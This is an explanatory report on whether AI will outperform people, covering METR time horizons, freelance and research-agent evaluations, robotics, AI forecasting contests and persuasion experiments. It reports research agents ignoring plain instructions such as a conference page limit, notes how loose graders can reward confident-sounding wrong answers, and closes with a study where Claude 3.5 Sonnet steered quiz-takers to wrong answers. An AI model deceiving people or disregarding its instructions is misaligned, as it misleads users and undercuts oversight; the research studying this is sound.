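In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about AI self-improvement because they thought it could not remove the outside limits, although they admitted in a footnote that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. A year later, they were paying it much more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, though the research agents they evaluated failed open-ended tests. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society.

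They now criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them. The second view can mean resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to a month, patients would still wait more than eight years. Many people stop after identifying this bottleneck, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether testing could be faster, perhaps through regulatory changes or computer-simulated trials.

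Those two remedies work on different kinds of delay. A government can shorten the months a company spends waiting for approval, but seeing whether patients relapse within five years takes five years unless a simulation can predict the answer. Better AI could make such a prediction possible, which would loosen what looks like an institutional limit.

### Whether this denies the broad claim

Machines could outperform people at everything and still be adopted slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

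Narayanan and Kapoor deny the broad claim for the foreseeable future, but mostly on other grounds. In the joint article, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

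They leave the more distant future open. They expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, in the sense that machines now do far more physical work than people. This is a claim about how much of the work AI would do, not about whether it would be better than people at every task. People are still better than machines at dressing a wound, for example, even though machines do most of the world's lifting and digging.

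Only their argument about learning from use implies that institutions can limit machine ability itself. If a machine can master nursing only by working on wards, a hospital that keeps it out also keeps it from improving. If it can learn enough from simulations, recordings and a few willing hospitals, the other hospitals can delay its use but not its improvement.

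## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended and physical work?

How fast an AI system can learn a kind of work depends partly on how quickly its developers can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A computer can test a short program in seconds, but it takes longer to find out whether a line of research was worth starting or whether a nurse said the right thing to a frightened patient.

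AI has improved most on tasks whose results are easy to check. Premise 3 of the case for AI surpassing people is that different abilities rise together. If that is right, AI should also improve at other kinds of work. By late 2026, researchers had measured AI on enough freelance work, research and robotics to give a first idea of whether this is happening.

### Why training favours tasks with a quick score

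Developers do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and score. For a programming problem, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes many different solutions to the same problem.
2. A checking program runs each solution against a set of tests and scores it.
3. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely.
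4. The developers move on to the next problem.

If a model solves a hard problem only 1% of the time, a thousand attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. Checking all thousand attempts takes about 17 minutes if each test takes a second. If each attempt were instead a plan for a research project that took a year to judge, the developers would have to run a thousand year-long projects to learn as much.

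The scores also have to be accurate. Suppose the developers replace the tests with a marker, human or AI, who passes every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones. About 10 good answers and 50 bad ones now pass, so the training rewards five bad answers for every good one. If those bad answers share a trait, such as a confident tone, the model learns it.

A checker also helps after training. If that same model makes 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker picks out the attempt that worked. Without a checker, the user has no way to tell which answer is right.

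According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI had begun to improve faster on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had little early data for that test and could have missed one. WeirdML is also easy to score, but recent training had not focused on problems in that format, so progress depends on what developers choose to train for as well as what they can check.

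### Mathematics

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The conjecture matters because these points govern how prime numbers are distributed. By 2020, mathematicians had proved it for about 42% of the zeros. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model raised that figure to more than 66%, a result Anthropic reported in August 2026. An Anthropic employee with no training in mathematics set the model to work on the problem. It generated more than 600 initial ideas and directed about sixty other AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop).

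On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first but wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. Nobody had to read it, because it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community ran independent checks and certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People only had to confirm that the statement the computer had checked was the Riemann hypothesis.

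Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, so AI has done something that no person managed alone. But Lean cannot check whether a question is worth asking, and a person chose this one.

AI models score higher on tests of advanced mathematics than on tests of some much more ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6%, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

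### How long a task AI can finish

METR compares models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

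The trend is better established than any single estimate. METR's usual method assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

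The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the analysis to allow for this, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers, a possible bias that remains untested.

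METR has also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving at this kind of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year earlier METR had placed every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". METR has too few such tasks to tell much about how fast models are improving.

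METR (2026) saw the same split when it examined an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. It judged the model a substantial step beyond an earlier one on checkable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Tasks that employees hand over

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time when staff assign the work. According to Faisal's summary, this was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly six hours and nine hours, respectively, for the same models.

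Critics of this comparison point out that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length, and the measure would not measure ability. But other requests are only vague or depend on something said in a meeting, and a good employee can often handle those. The gap is probably due partly to a flaw in the measure and partly to a real weakness in the models.

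OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work don't use the 80% threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the agents' horizon on OpenAI's work is probably around two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

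The agents also succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Engineers can usually test whether such code works, so ease of checking does not fully explain the uneven results. Long programs that must fit into a large existing system may be hard for other reasons.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described the company's system as an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Epoch AI, which is outside the big companies, reached a similar verdict in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It tried six models, including the two at the top of its general index of AI ability, on tasks from its own work, and none met the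 standard it expects of employees.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, such as architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

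The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three later models, and Anthropic published its own figures in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Source of the result | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025 | Best agent at the time | 2.5% |
| Center for AI Safety | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
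| Center for AI Safety | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Center for AI Safety | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

This is some of the best evidence that AI is also improving at work that can't be checked automatically, since no program can determine whether a client would accept an animation. The rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Some of the increase came from better software around the models, which gives them tools and keeps them working, but anyone using an AI system would get that software too.

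Still, Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who cannot predict which ones will have to check them all. The index also scores only the finished product. Freelancers have to find clients, work out what they want and sometimes persuade them to change their minds, and an AI system could do well on the index without these skills. A finished drawing is also much easier to judge than most open-ended work, because an evaluator can compare it with a professional's. A hospital can follow only one five-year plan, so an evaluator cannot compare the results with those of an alternative.

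### Choosing experiments

Researchers often use "taste" to mean a sense of which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so nobody could gain an advantage by programming faster.

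Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the computing power to do equally well. AI models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Beating the best of a group is much harder than beating the average. But the experts were recruited to work on somebody else's problem, and a scientist who has spent years on that problem might do better than any of them. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so an advantage here also matters directly to the self-improvement loop.

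### Six days on an unanswered question

A group of researchers called CRUX, several of whom expect AI's effects to be slow, tested whole research projects instead. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their method a shadow evaluation:

1. They took the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training.
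2. They gave the question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web.
3. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. It could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.
4. An author of the original paper graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

They did this for two papers. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

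The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete typeset papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and ask for a clearer rewrite. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

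Both papers failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the table paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders found the early ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The table agent tried six approaches on small tests and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it committed to a paper arguing that no such method would work, which its grader called "a huge leap".

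Both projects failed despite feedback from the AI reviewer built into the set-up, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored plain instructions, including the conference's page limit, and exceeding that limit would have disqualified both papers.

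Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for it. The earlier agents had spent too little of their budgets, but this one spent too much, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found real data, an improvement on the first agent's largely artificial data, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new.

### How both results can be true

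| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, with one repeat on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Number of problems | 8 | 2 |
| The AI's job | Design experiments and draw conclusions | The whole project, from reading to finished paper |
| Standard | The best attempts by recruited experts | Acceptance at a leading conference |
| Result | 2.3 times as efficient | Both papers rejected |

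The models' age explains part of the difference. If efficiency on TasteVal doubles every three months, a model three months older than Opus 5.5 would have been only about level with the best experts. Even that would be impressive, so age alone does not explain such poor papers.

The division of labour explains more of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn needed a way to score each attempt's results in order to calculate efficiency. The shadow agents had to decide for themselves when a question was answered, and they did this worst. A model can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to detect that the whole approach has failed. The shadow projects also ran for days, long enough for agents to lose track of their instructions and budgets.

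Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they were stuck, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. But any specialist could check the graders' objections about the papers' tiny samples and unsupported conclusions, and the AI reviewer, which had no competing paper of its own, raised the same objections.

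Other researchers got much more out of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on the table question. Gusev and Bernal Neira told swarms of agents, some of them running Sol, to make "real, correct, useful progress" in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many drafts and proofs that the researchers expected to need months to review them all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

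Those agents had an easier assignment in one important way, because they had a whole field to work in and could keep only what succeeded, while each shadow agent had one question to answer. Much of the swarms' work was also theoretical, so agents could verify some of it by proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira think a lot of the swarms' work looks like the small advances that make up most of a working scientist's output, but they do not yet know how much of it is new.

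They also warn that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date. This applies to the shadow evaluations because the two models tested are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until someone repeats the method with current models, the rejections are good evidence of what AI could do in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence of what it could do in December.

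### Robots in factories and simulations

Moravec's paradox is the observation that a small child's perception and movement are harder for machines than adult reasoning. Evolution is one reason for this, and the data available for training AI is another. Developers could train language models on the vast amount of text people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel when they button a shirt.

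Physical work is often easy to check, such as whether a part is in a box, but attempts are slow and can break things. A robot that takes 30 seconds to pack a part can make 2,880 attempts in a day, while a data centre can run that many short programs almost at once. Simulated robots can practise faster, but they will learn habits that fail in the real world if the simulation gets friction, weight or soft materials wrong.

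Robots have nevertheless begun to do useful work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is impressive for a machine with general-purpose hands, but at one part every 30 seconds, it would mean about 38 failures in an eight-hour shift.

Failures matter more when a job has many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time and a job has twenty steps, it completes the whole job only 44% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to 97%. Retrying is easier on a production line, where a dropped part can usually be picked up again, than in a kitchen, where a dropped glass may break.

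In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models, rather than models built for robots, ten tasks to complete by controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is direct evidence for premise 3, since a model known mainly for text and code could also control a simulated body. However, most adults would succeed far more often, and the test put no real objects at risk.

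Ordinary homes and building sites are much harder for robots than either setting. A car factory can arrange the parts, the lighting and the people around the robot. A cleaner works in a different kitchen at every address, with pets and toys in the way. On a building site, a floor that was safe to cross one day may have a hole in it the next. A plumber who opens a wall often has to work out what somebody else did there thirty years ago, in a cramped and poorly lit space.

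The claim that AI will do nearly everything better includes this work, but a 96% success rate at packing parts is weak evidence of how well AI will do it. Speed and price also matter, so a robot that took an hour to make a bed perfectly would still be worse at the job than a hotel cleaner.

### What this means for premise 3

The evidence supports the weaker version of premise 3, that successive models improve at most things but very unevenly. As models got better at proofs, they also got much better at freelance projects, and their judgement in METR's tests improved. Their worse results are mostly on work where someone has to decide what counts as success, or where each attempt uses up time and materials.

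It is less clear why these abilities rise together. Practice at mathematics may teach a model general skills, such as planning and catching its own mistakes. Or companies may be training their models on one kind of work after another, including the kinds that well-known tests measure. Either would raise scores on the Remote Labor Index, but only the first would make models better at work they weren't trained for.

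Whether success carries over would matter less if developers could make open-ended tasks checkable. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use AI reviewers to score research during training. Their experiment can't confirm this, because both papers under review were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A simple test would be to see whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones in a mixed set.

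Where no reliable score exists, a machine would have to learn as new employees do, by trying the work and remembering what went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and kept notes on what they learned. After 30 games, none of them had improved. Newer models may do better, but work without a reliable score provides less feedback than a board game, where players can at least see whether they won.

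## How far can anyone improve on people at predicting and persuading people?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They thought teams of people with simple automated tools would be especially hard to beat. Elections can test the forecasting part of this prediction, because forecasts can be scored reliably once the winner is known.

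Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes their prediction and their reason for it, which is that chance affects these activities so much that some error is unavoidable, and skilled people are already close to that limit. Alexander, a blogger who usually disagrees with them, had looked for a decisive refutation and not found one. He treats forecasting as a test case because if AI stops improving at it once it matches the best people, it may do the same in research and other skills.

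### The error nobody can remove

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of a forecast's error that no forecaster could remove with the information available. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how large this part can be. For one question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Take a candidate whose true chance of winning is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. On average, that comes to

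0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to score better than 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect to score only 0.01 worse. Luck easily hides a difference this small. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice the typical swing from luck only after about 340 questions like this one.

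But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen the candidate's private polling may have good reason to say 90%. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates error caused by lack of knowledge, which research could in theory remove, from randomness that nobody could ever model. It stresses that nobody can establish how much of each there is, especially in open systems that keep changing. So a limit of 0.21 applies only to forecasters with the same information, and a machine may be able to find more.

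### Chaos and hurricanes

More information helps less in a chaotic system, where small errors grow quickly. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about twenty days.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers whether there is a limit to how well human societies can be predicted, in which case even a superhuman intelligence might predict them only a little better than people do. It also points out that such a limit would not mean people are close to it.

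AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors doubled daily, gaining that extra day through better measurement alone would require measuring everything twice as precisely. DeepMind gained it by training a model on records of past weather.

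Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model had also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. It predicted storm strength only about as well as they did. Even though weather is famously chaotic and the center's forecasters are trained and have excellent tools, there was still a lot of room to improve on their predictions of storms' paths.

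Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics, so these results don't refute it. Storms are easier to predict than coups because they all obey the same physics and forecasters have records of thousands of them. Coups are much rarer, and plotters learn from previous ones.

### AI against professional forecasters

The best test of the prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs a series of contests called FutureEval. AI systems, or "bots", and professional forecasters answer the same questions about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. A typical successful bot works like this:

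1. The program breaks the question into smaller ones and searches the news and the web for each.
2. It throws out sources that are old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models, or several runs of one model, each reason about the evidence and give a probability.
4. The program combines the probabilities, often by taking the median.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software of this kind helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Much of the advantage over people is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built the bot, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best people.

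For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
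| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means, roughly, that the professionals gave the actual outcome a 61% chance where the bots gave it 50%. A gap of 0.26 points means 50.1% rather than 50%. The *p*-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time.

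The teams may still differ in skill. Metaculus reported an uncertainty range of −4.87 to 2.37 in spring, over 99 shared questions, so a contest of that size can miss a real lead of two or three points. Metaculus would need over 800 questions to detect a lead of 1.25 points if luck played as large a part.

Individual professionals still have an edge. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots helps a lot, probably because they make different mistakes, but only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

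The professionals forecast separately, and Metaculus combined their answers afterwards. The prediction was about teams, whose members can discuss a question and may do better as a result. But de Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI for research, so the human score may partly reflect AI's ability.

AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that is open to everyone and has about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places, the first time any AI had won. But De Neufville compares these cups to exhibition matches, and luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, especially when the winner is the best of a large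 field.

### What ForecastBench adds

ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. They mentioned that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to catch up in ten to fifteen years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

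Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the October 2026 scores on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

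As Harford explains, a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving every event that happened a 68.9% chance and every event that didn't 31.1%, which is a Brier score of about 0.097. The best people and machines forecast much better than guesswork but are far from perfect.

The evidence that machines match superforecasters is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the machines have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its description of the test is accurate.

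Entrants can also do well on half of ForecastBench's questions by copying a price. These questions mostly come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and the organisers give most entrants a recent price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that copying the price alone would score 70.93 on these questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than if they had simply copied it.

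Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The closest were the superforecasters' median, which scored 4.67 points above the score for copying the market price, and a system from the company Cassi, which scored 5.67 above it. So the best people and the best AI may each add something to a market price, but neither adds much. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasters are near a limit, but it would also fit if the market, the people and the AI systems were all missing the same things.

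### Predicting one person's life

Researchers can collect data on thousands of individual lives, so lives might be easier to predict than wars. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well lives can be predicted by running a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

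Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best entries reduced squared error by only about 20% for grades and material hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. A standard statistical model using four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well as the best machine learning. The complicated methods should have beaten this simple model easily if better analysis were all that was missing.

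The contest does not show that lives are unpredictable in principle, because about 4,200 families is very few for learning from 13,000 variables and the surveys missed a lot. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that many outcomes should stay hard to predict even with complex methods and large datasets, partly because some important events happen after the data are collected and others never enter the data.

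A much larger dataset did help with a different outcome. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Danish records of jobs, income and health covering millions of people. The model predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, in a test group where about half had died. But serious illness usually shows up in medical records, and there may be no similar record of what happens before a teenager stops doing homework.

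### How much room is left above the best people

Daniel Reeves thinks forecasters may already be close to the limit. Alexander's reply to him, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, describes the evidence from a study Reeves co-wrote in 2010. In that study, prediction markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people betting their own money can hardly beat a formula, perhaps the remaining errors are due to chance and nobody can do much better.

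Alexander objects that sport is a special case. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep matches close, because people wouldn't watch a sport whose results were obvious in advance. Markets' Brier scores for sport were only 0.04 better than the score from always predicting 50%, while those of Metaculus's professional forecasters are 0.13 better. World events are therefore much more predictable than the sports results in Reeves's study.

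Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. That answers the point about close matches but has little bearing on politics. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

Alexander estimates how far AI could surpass the best people at forecasting by assuming a lead as large as each of three earlier advances. For each, he estimates the probability an AI with that lead would give to an event that a market puts at 50% and that will in fact happen. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures if the AI's probabilities are accurate.

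| Size of the advance | AI's average forecast | Expected Brier score (0.25 for the market) | Equivalent to sorting 50% questions into |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 54% | 0.23 | 64% and 36% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite team | 56% | 0.22 | 67% and 33% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 62% | 0.19 | 75% and 25% |

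Individual forecasts could be more useful than the small rise in the average from 50% to 54% suggests. An AI that could sort even-money questions into those with a 64% chance and those with a 36% chance would make an average profit of 28 cents on every dollar it bet at even odds. A government deciding where to send aid would also benefit from knowing which group a country was in.

These are estimates by analogy. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so the size of chess programs' lead over people can't be used to estimate how much luck there is in a civil war. The evidence for Samotsvety's record comes partly from its own publicity. Still, the estimates show that it could be possible to improve usefully on the best people even if most error is irreducible.

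There is some direct evidence that top forecasters make avoidable errors. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. A single surprise could be bad luck, but forecasters could correct for errors that keep going in the same direction.

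Forecasters also have room to improve on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget, which matter most to anyone choosing a policy. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there still thought it was behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see how widely results vary from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real election.

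As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds for forecasting. AI has caught up with professional teams on short-range questions but has not clearly passed them. However, it closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year. A lead of four or five points over the professionals for several seasons would refute the prediction. Their reason for the prediction looks weaker than the prediction, since nobody has shown that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and in weather forecasting they were not. AI is also already faster and far cheaper. One forecast Alexander bought took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and charge thousands.

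### Persuading people against their own interest

The claim about persuasion is narrower than it may seem. Refuting it would require evidence that AI is meaningfully better than *trained* people at persuading others to *act* against their own interest. Most experiments test only whether AI can change opinions, and many compare it with untrained people or include no human persuaders.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the claim. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans online. Some took a quiz, with a bonus for correct answers, while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and for a wrong one on others.

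| Persuader | Correct answers when steered towards the truth | Correct answers when steered away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Another participant | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

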